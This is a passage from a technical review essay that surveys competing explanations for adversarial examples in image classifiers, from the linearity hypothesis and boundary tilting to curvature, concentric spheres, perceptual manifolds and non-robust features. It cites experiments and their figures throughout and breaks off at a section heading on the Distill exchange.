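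*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the original argument in a different way. Goodfellow and colleagues treated the average weight m as fixed, but networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights. Standard initialization gives each weight a typical size proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the scores at about the same size however many inputs there are. The aligned shift is then proportional to ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n. This is slower growth than Goodfellow and colleagues thought, but the shift still grows relative to the score.

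Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for untrained ReLU networks of many designs. To test whether it also held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the size of the gradients grew in proportion to √n and the networks became easier to fool. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, with enough of it, eliminated it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

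These results are compatible with Tanay and Griffin's. Doubling an image's width and height turns each pixel into four identical ones, and a linear classifier can give each copy a quarter of the old weight. Its scores and the sum of its weights' sizes then stay the same, so an attacker needs the same ε as before. Tanay and Griffin's classifier penalised large weights, which favours this even spreading. If the weights start out random, however, there are four times as many of them and each is half as large, so the sum of their sizes doubles. Ordinary training rewards correct answers and does little to remove this excess.

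*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) supports the same reading. It proves that enlarging MNIST images by copying pixels does not change the best achievable robustness if the L2 budget grows with the image. Yet ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the larger images, which the paper attributes to weak training.

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The larger versions therefore contained more detail. They trained 192 networks. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of between about 6 and more than 20 from the smallest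 size to the largest. Under the square-root rule, it would have fallen by a factor of 39. However, nearly all of these networks were adversarially trained, which would be expected to weaken the effect. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the networks or in how images are distributed in a high-dimensional space.

Tanay and Griffin were right that having many inputs does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable. But their constant ratio does not hold for ordinarily trained networks, which become easier to fool as images get larger.

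### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin also objected that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. It assigned weights near zero to the noisy half and near one to the other half. Moving an image to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it further produced a real member of the other class.

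The arithmetic of the linear argument shows why. For any linear classifier, the smallest ε that brings an image to the boundary is the size of its score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes:

ε = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

In the half-noise problem, 5,000 pixels each have a weight of about one. A black image and a white image differ in score by 5,000, so each is 2,500 from the boundary, and ε must be 2,500/5,000, or half the brightness range. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, a score of 0.5 and weights adding up to 100 give an ε of only 0.005. The black and white classes differ as much as possible at every pixel the classifier uses, so an attacker cannot use the weights more efficiently than the natural difference between the classes does.

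Tanay and Griffin's objection refutes the statement by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", but not their more cautious claim that a linear model *can* have them. It also shows that the hypothesis is incomplete, because whether small changes matter depends on how strongly the data separate the classes along the weight vector. Tanay and Griffin try to supply this missing part with their own proposal, boundary tilting.

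They also doubted that we can learn much about deep networks from vulnerable linear classifiers. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and vary smoothly across the image, while those that fool GoogLeNet are too faint to see and vary like fine noise. Enlarging the digits did not remove this difference. A theory that treats both cases as the same effect should predict how large a perturbation each needs, and the linear argument alone does not.

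Surveys have repeated Tanay and Griffin's verdict on the linearity hypothesis more readily than their reasons for it. Machado and colleagues report that Tanay and Griffin rejected the hypothesis as "insufficient" and "unconvincing", and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also quotes "unconvincing". In Tanay and Griffin's paper, that word describes the argument about dimension. Later experiments have weakened both sides' claims about dimension more than their other claims. Tanay and Griffin's stronger objection to the hypothesis is their example of the half-noise classes.

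### How linear networks are in practice

If a network were exactly linear around an image, the fast gradient sign method would find the best perturbation in one step. But attacks with many steps are more effective. Salvatore and colleagues count this against the linearity hypothesis and take it as a sign that local nonlinearity matters.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the linear approximation much more accurate. They trained some CIFAR-10 networks with many-step adversarial training and others with only a penalty on large input gradients. The two methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and a network's average gradient size predicted its vulnerability almost exactly, however it was trained. But their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3 steps out of 255, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit is eight steps. Both findings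 could be right, because a network can be nearly linear over the shorter distance and noticeably nonlinear over the longer one.

For untrained networks, mathematicians have proved that a single gradient step is enough. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended earlier proofs for fully connected networks to convolutional ones, the type most common in image recognition. They considered networks with random weights and two classes, and established three facts that hold with high probability:

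- The score at the image is no larger than some constant a.
- The input gradient there has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by no more than C/3.

The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more throughout that region. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. A more technical version of the proof replaces the continuous path with one step. For a typical image with n inputs, the distance needed is roughly the length of the image vector divided by √n, which is essentially the smallest possible.

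The third fact is an exact form of the linearity hypothesis, because a function is close to linear where its gradient hardly changes. These networks are also untrained, so their vulnerability cannot come from training data. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes the ReLU, and it applies to the initial weights, which training changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found one sign that some of the initial sensitivity survives away from the training data. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images.

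### Training images that stop counting

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, attribute adversarial examples to a different gradient, the one used in training, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter. With the usual loss, the signal that a training image sends back through the correct label's score is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives that label. The signal is 0.9 when that probability is 10% and 0.01 when it is 99%.

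This difference in influence produces the "evolutionary stalling" that Akhtar and colleagues list, in which images the network already classifies correctly stay close to the decision boundary. Rozsa and colleagues' remedy, Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG), scales up the weaker gradients in each training batch so that training continues to move the boundary away from correctly classified images.

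The results seem at first to support the theory strongly. On MNIST, training with BANG cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from more than 90% to between 1.5% and 4.5%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99%. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate from about 96% to between 34% and 46%.

Most of this improvement is misleading. Rozsa and colleagues report that almost every failed attack on MNIST, and most of those on CIFAR-10, failed because the input gradient was zero everywhere, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A second attack that did not rely on the gradient of the loss still succeeded on at least 94% of images in both datasets, but it needed larger changes. On CIFAR-10, their average L-infinity norm rose from about 20 brightness steps to between 48 and 77. This is better evidence that BANG moved the boundary away from the images, but it comes from one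 attack, and another might have succeeded with smaller changes.

Robustness to random noise improved too. The share of the strongest distortions that changed the label fell from 20% to 3% on MNIST, but only from 46% to 39% on CIFAR-10. The experiments support the idea that ordinary training leaves some images too close to the boundary, but they do not show that stalling is the main reason. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that training beyond the point of lowest loss severely damaged robustness, whereas stalling alone would suggest only that robustness stops improving.

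### What a saliency map can show

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* sets out in detail how the same input gradient can serve both an attack and a heat map. Near an image x₀, the probability f that a network gives to label c is approximately:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + g·(x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of f at x₀, with one number for each input. A saliency map displays the size of each number as the brightness of the corresponding pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the probability a great deal.

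With the usual loss, J = −log f, the gradient of the loss is −g/f, which points exactly opposite to g, so the map and the fast gradient sign method both use the components of g. The map shows their sizes and usually omits their signs, while the attack uses only their signs. The attack therefore changes a pixel that is dark on the map by as much as a bright one, and thousands of dark pixels can together contribute more to the error than the few bright ones.

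More elaborate maps also have counterparts among attacks. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, which resembles an attack that takes many small steps. SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image, and an attacker could reverse the averaged map in the same way.

The map of an adversarial example can reveal that the image has been altered. The review shows a picture of a sandal, altered so that a network classifies it as a shirt. The map for this classification looks different from the map for a real shirt. Several research groups have used such differences to detect adversarial examples, by training a second classifier on the maps of clean and adversarial images. One system, X-Ensemble, trains several detectors on different kinds of map and combines their outputs.

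These detectors are vulnerable because attackers can choose a perturbation that controls both the label and the attribution map. Attackers can also change the map while barely changing the answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains this geometrically. In a ReLU network, the score is made of linear pieces that join without gaps, but each piece has its own slope. A tiny step across a join barely changes the score, but the gradient, and therefore the map, can jump to very different values.

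*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* points out that defects in a saliency map can reveal that a network is vulnerable, but their absence does not show that it is safe. The networks trained with BANG are an extreme case. Where the gradient of the loss is zero, the map is blank, which suggests that no pixel matters. The attack that did not use this gradient still fooled these networks on nearly every image.

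An accurate map of a classifier's gradient does not settle why adversarial examples exist. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so researchers studying the same classifier see the same map. Goodfellow and colleagues looked at the weights that separate 3s from 7s and thought that a person would not readily connect them with either digit. Tanay and Griffin looked at nearly identical weights and saw the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues took the classifier as a simple model of what goes wrong in deep networks, while Tanay and Griffin took it as a sensible classifier with a different and milder problem.

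The same difficulty arises with adversarially trained networks, whose gradients look more like the objects in the images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues argued that the gradients are clearer because the network relies on different features. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers a geometric conjecture instead: adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary, and since the gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, it then points along the data manifold. Both explanations predict clearer gradients, so examining more gradients will not show which is correct.

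## Decision boundaries and the geometry of data

A gradient describes a classifier at a single point, whereas geometric explanations concern how close the decision boundary runs to natural images, how it bends, and which inputs lie on the far side. They all have to explain how a network can separate two classes almost perfectly even though nearly every image of one class has a close neighbour that the network puts in the other.

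### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial pockets to the rational numbers, which come arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, even though a randomly chosen number is almost certain to be irrational. Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a classifier that labels a number "positive" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational, and "negative" otherwise. The classifier is almost certain to label a randomly chosen number correctly, but it mislabels rational numbers arbitrarily close to that number.

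Pockets like these would explain why neither test sets nor random noise turn up adversarial examples, but it is hard to say why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues suspected the strong nonlinearity of deep networks, but their own measurements count against this. On MNIST, they reduced accuracy to zero with an average distortion of 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. A linear classifier has a flat boundary between any two classes, so it can't contain such pockets.

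Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested the size of the pockets. If they were small, a little extra noise or blur should push an adversarial example out. With a convolutional network for MNIST, blurring cut the error on adversarial examples from 100% to 43.8%, but it also raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Adding random noise to the input and to every hidden layer corrected just over 35% of the adversarial examples, with a similar rise in error on clean digits. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the "blind spots" are relatively large and continuous. The results are evidence against tiny pockets, but they don't show that there are large ones. Noise moves an image only slightly in any one direction, so it would also fail to bring back an image that had crossed a broad, flat boundary.

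### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also rejected the linear explanation, and they proposed a single tilted boundary in place of the pockets. Such a boundary can divide the data manifold cleanly in two and still lie close to the images on both sides where it extends beyond the manifold.

Suppose, as a two-dimensional example, that every cat is at the point (−1, 0) and every dog is at (1, 0). The data manifold is then the horizontal axis. A vertical boundary through the origin classifies every image correctly, and each dog is at a distance of 1 from it. If the boundary rotates around the origin by an angle θ, it still crosses the horizontal axis at the same point, so every image keeps its label, but the distance from each dog to the boundary shrinks to cos θ.

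| Tilt | Distance to the boundary | Horizontal part of the shortest step | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |

At a tilt of 80°, an attacker needs a perturbation only about a sixth as large as the original. Nearly all of it is vertical, a direction in which natural images never vary. Random noise in thousands of dimensions rarely points that way.

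Real data vary at least a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary will change some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° relabels only 0.2% of the points, so accuracy on a test set would hardly change, but the typical distance to the boundary falls by about 84%.

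Tanay and Griffin measured the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its boundary and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. Tilting the boundary away from the nearest-centroid one may reduce errors, but any tilt beyond the most accurate position only adds vulnerability. They blamed this excess tilt on overfitting. In their experiments with support vector machines, a strong penalty on large weights brought the boundary close to the nearest-centroid one, and a very weak penalty led to strong adversarial examples. Machado and colleagues write that the necessary perturbation gets smaller as the degree of tilting decreases, which can mislead because it is true only of the angle between the boundary and the data. The angle Tanay and Griffin measured grows as the perturbation shrinks.

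According to the hypothesis, vulnerability comes from directions in which the data hardly vary. Izmailov and colleagues removed such features and robustness barely improved, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The proofs also cover only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin called their drawing of a tilted boundary a severe oversimplification of what happens in a deep network.

### Curvature and random noise

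Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much random noise is needed to cross a boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the image, the shortest perturbation that reaches it has length r and points straight at it. A step of length t in a random direction gets only about t/√d closer, where d is the number of inputs, because its length is spread over all d dimensions, so the noise must have a length of about r√d. For the ImageNet classifier VGG-F, √d is about 400, so random noise has to be plainly visible to cross a boundary that an invisible perturbation can cross.

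Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same rule holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary does not bend too much. To measure the bending, they find the largest ball on each side of the boundary that touches it at a given point without crossing it. The curvature is one divided by the smallest radius of these balls over all points. A flat boundary has room for balls of any size, so its curvature is zero.

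The proof also covers an attacker who can move the image only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The perturbation must then be about r√(d/m) long, so an attacker with access to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum length. Fawzi and colleagues checked this on four networks with 1,000 images each. At 1% of the dimensions, the perturbations were on average between 4% and 10% longer than the formula predicts. In a looser demonstration, they fooled a network with a perturbation made up entirely of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

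This close agreement suggests that the boundaries near natural images are almost flat. Two-dimensional slices also looked flat, except where the boundaries of several classes meet, but Fawzi and colleagues did not estimate the curvature itself, which is hard to do in so many dimensions. Franceschi (2018) later derived the same √d rule for other kinds of noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. All these results take the distance r as given, so they explain why noise is so much weaker than an attack, but not why the boundary is so close.

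### Directions shared by many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2016 that one perturbation can fool a network on most photographs because the decision boundaries near different photographs face in similar directions. The shortest step from an image to the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, and they found that the perpendiculars for many images lie mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images.

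Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*, examined whether this is enough. Suppose the boundary is flat near every image, each image is at distance 1 from it, and the perpendiculars lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then some vector of length roughly √m changes the label of most images when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is at most nine, so the classifier is vulnerable to very small universal perturbations. In deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the guaranteed perturbation is much bigger than those attackers find.

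They therefore added curvature to the model. A person who walks parallel to a straight wall never reaches it, but in a round room any path soon ends at the wall. In the same way, if the boundary curls around an image, a sideways step can cross it. Where the boundary near most images curls with a curvature of at least κ along most directions of one m-dimensional subspace, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation with a length of about:

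1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

The proof also provides a method, since almost any random vector from that subspace should work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network. They averaged the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images, took the directions of greatest average curvature, and drew random vectors from the subspace these directions span. The vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the size that ordinary noise would need. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars did worse, which is consistent with the flat model's weaker guarantee.

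The 2017 paper's finding is consistent with the flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues reported, because the boundary is flat in most directions and curves strongly in a few. A random slice will almost always miss those few. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates this with slices of a single network's boundary near one image, some highly curved and others flat. Jetley and colleagues confirmed in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) that the curved directions are largely the same from image to image.

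A shared subspace also explains why the weakness is hard to remove by training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images with ten universal perturbations, but a newly computed perturbation still changed the labels of 76.2% of photographs, down from 93.7%. The network had become robust to only some of the subspace's many directions.

Explanations other than curvature have also been proposed. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) sorts the explanations into geometric ones and ones based on features. The evidence for the second kind is that a network's scores for a perturbed photograph correlate strongly with its scores for the universal perturbation alone but, as Akhtar and colleagues report, only weakly with its scores for the clean photograph. The network seems to treat the perturbation as the picture's content and the photograph as background. Shared curvature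 could be a geometric effect of this response, so the two explanations may be compatible.

### Leaving the manifold

Tilting puts the nearest adversarial examples off the data manifold. Other researchers explained adversarial examples entirely by their position off the manifold, arguing that training determines how a network behaves on natural images but not elsewhere. If so, adversarial examples should differ measurably from natural images, and a system that detects them or moves them back onto the manifold should be safe.

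Gu and Rigazio had tried something similar in 2014. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. It removed at least 90% of the errors, even when the adversarial examples were made on classifiers not used in its training. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form a new network, and an attacker can use its gradient too. Fooling this combined network took an average distortion of 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the convolutional classifier alone.

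Detectors have done little better. As Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Spheres*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. This is stronger evidence against using the off-manifold idea for detection than against the idea itself, because an adversarial example can be off the manifold and still escape a particular detector.

A more direct objection is that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues, who found such examples in 2019, and conclude that leaving the manifold cannot be the full explanation. It may still be part of the explanation. According to *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, adversarial training brings a network's adversarial examples closer to the manifold, and training against a stronger attack brings them closer still. This would be expected if ordinary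 networks had an additional, off-manifold weakness that adversarial training removes.

### Two concentric spheres

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs lies, so Gilmer and colleagues invented a task with a known manifold. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. Their attack follows the gradient but returns the point to its original sphere after every step, so the result always belongs to the original class.

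Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, and it then classified 20 million new points without error. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

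A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here z is the input after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every α is between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was no more than about one in 100 billion. Yet most of its coefficients were outside this range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number). A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attacker shifts the point towards the axes with bad coefficients, so they no longer cancel out. With unlimited training data, the same network found a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. However, when the researchers started a network from a perfect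 solution, it stopped being perfect within 1,000 steps of further training, because the training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about:

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. To keep errors as far as possible from everything else, a classifier would have to put them all in a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the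 error rate to about two in a million.

They trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and measured distances close to this limit in all of them. In this task, the networks' boundaries are therefore about as good as their error rates allow, and the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to make it more accurate. Adversarial examples also have no special property that could be used to detect them, since almost every error is close to some correctly classified point.

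Neither conclusion carries over easily to photographs, or even to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors for MNIST that covers 1% of the data and lies an average distance of 6.59 from it. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would permit far more robustness than ordinary training achieves. One reason the digits differ from a sphere is that they vary mostly along a few directions, while a sphere extends equally in all of them. Errors at the far end of one of those few directions are a long way from most images. Adversarial training is further evidence, since it makes networks more robust without improving their accuracy, and often reduces it.

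Vulnerability is not inevitable even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier that needs only a modest amount of data. It links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2, the typical distance between points on the inner sphere. The inner points then form one tightly connected group while the outer points stay isolated, and a small perturbation does not change this pattern. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the limit as a warning about geometry and says it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

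*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the related argument that dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions naturally produces adversarial examples in which only a few inputs change, though they may change by a lot. It does not deal with faint changes to every pixel, for which most of the other geometric accounts were designed.

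### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but not that of the input space or the data. They look at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For class c, it contains every possible image x with:

p(c | x) > 0.9

They sample this set by starting from an image of random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it passes 0.9, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

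The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, it is:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three equal variances give a value of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5 because one direction dominates. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than twice the first for a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the samples, or half of them on a line and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Estimating a high dimension reliably this way would take an impossible number of samples, so the large values below are lower bounds.

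| Network and images | Input dimensions | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: natural images | Neighbour estimate: network | Neighbour estimate: natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, cats at CIFAR-10 size | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
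| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not reported | not reported |

CLIP is a model that matches images to captions, so Salvatore and colleagues used a similarity score of at least 0.6 in place of a probability. Natural photographs reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption. The manifold for a caption of random letters had practically the same dimension as the one for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like static.

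The researchers call the mismatch between networks and people exponential because volume generally grows exponentially with dimension. In their account, the network's "cat" region fills so much of input space that every picture of a dog is close to it. They illustrate this with a random ellipsoid of d dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072. The distance shrinks as their account predicts, but it remains far too large for an attacker to cross, since a perturbation at the usual limit of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3.

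The theory predicts that robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension. In the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the neighbour estimate, still many times the values for natural images. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold rose from near zero in the networks with the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 in those with the lowest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern, and robust ImageNet networks showed both trends.

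The samples also changed. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, and no sample was recognisable. In a network with 71%, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions looked like a horse, a dog and a deer, at participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. But the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples were hardly closer to those of real photographs than expected by chance.

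Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers sampled. An ordinary network is easy to fool, so the search stops early, when the image is still almost the random one it began with. Pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, so a value of 3,060 may mainly reflect how short the search was. In that case, dimension and distance are not independent evidence. The fixed threshold of 90% could also matter, because robust networks typically give their correct answers on test images a probability of only 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore restricts their manifolds to unusually clear examples of a class.

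"Dimension" also has a looser meaning here than in geometry. If a network gives an image a probability above 0.9, it does the same for all images close enough to it in every direction. Every perceptual manifold therefore has as many dimensions as the input space, and the two measures show only how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional manifolds, so the evidence is consistent with high dimension causing vulnerability, but also with adversarial training producing both robustness and lower dimension. Training a network directly for low dimension and then attacking it would help to distinguish these explanations.

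## Non-robust features and the training data

Most geometric explanations describe where a decision boundary runs, but not why training puts it so close to natural images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the reason lies in the data. They say a network trained only for accuracy learns features such as ears and wheels, but also non-robust features, which are faint patterns that an attacker can reverse.

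### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an image into one number. They scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over the data. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation d within the budget:

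E[min y · f(x + d)] ≥ γ, with the minimum taken over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ, not even zero.

For example, suppose a measure of furriness averages 0.8 for dogs (y = +1) and −0.8 for cars (y = −1), and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. Its correlation with the label falls from 0.8 to 0.7 under attack, so it is robust. A faint texture that averages 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cars is also useful. But if the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its correlation falls to −0.2, and the texture indicates the wrong class on average.

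A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Ordinary training uses any feature that correlates with the label, so it gives some weight to the texture as well as the fur. In adversarial training, relying on the texture increases the loss.

### Two new training sets

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust features. They started with an adversarially trained network, whose next-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers that the last layer uses to compute the class scores. For each training image, say a frog, they picked another at random, say a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels in 1,000 small steps until its list nearly matched the frog's, and labelled the result "frog". Because the truck was chosen at random, whatever remained of it could not help predict the label. The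 useful patterns in the new set should therefore be those that the adversarially trained network relies on.

They built a non-robust set in the same way, but with an ordinary network. The pictures in this set still look like trucks, while those in the robust set look more like frogs. They also made versions of both sets that started from random noise instead of another photograph. They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on ordinary test images. The budgets in the table are L2 norms.

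| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust set from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
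| Ordinary, non-robust set from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget (0.25) from 4% to 48%, so the ordinary training method cannot be the whole cause of the weakness. But the network lost most of its robustness at the larger budget. The researchers traced part of the gap to a difference between the altered and the ordinary images. At the smaller budget, a network trained on the robust set had a robust accuracy of 77% on its own training images, 62% on new images altered in the same way, and 48% on the ordinary test images.

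### Learning from wrong labels

The best-known experiment in the paper uses adversarial examples as training data:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and perturb the image towards that class within an L2 budget of 0.5.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

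A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 2 out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. In the random-label set, each image got a random target. A network trained on this set labelled 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In the fixed-label set, each image's target was the next class in the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all deer were labelled "dog". A network trained on this set scored 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed labels.

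The fixed-label result is stronger evidence because every image that looks like a cat in that training set is labeled "deer". A network that relied on visible shapes would also call cats "deer" in the test and score close to zero. The trained network gave this shifted answer for only 16.2% of test images. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8%. The perturbations from the ordinary network must therefore have carried information that a network can use to recognize real deer.

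This is evidence against the view that adversarial examples are only a by-product of overfitting, because a quirk of one network's training images would not help another network classify new photographs. Tanay and Griffin had suspected that boundary tilting was a by-product of overfitting.

### Why the examples should transfer

If the faint patterns are properties of the data, two networks trained on separate samples of the same data are likely to learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses a shared pattern for one network will then reverse it for the other.

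Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed-label set, which they had made with ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on clean images. They also trained each design on the original data and counted how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The designs that were more accurate after training on the fixed-label set were also fooled more often, even when only the intended wrong label counted as a success. But five designs are a small sample, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce both results.

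### The exchange in *Distill*

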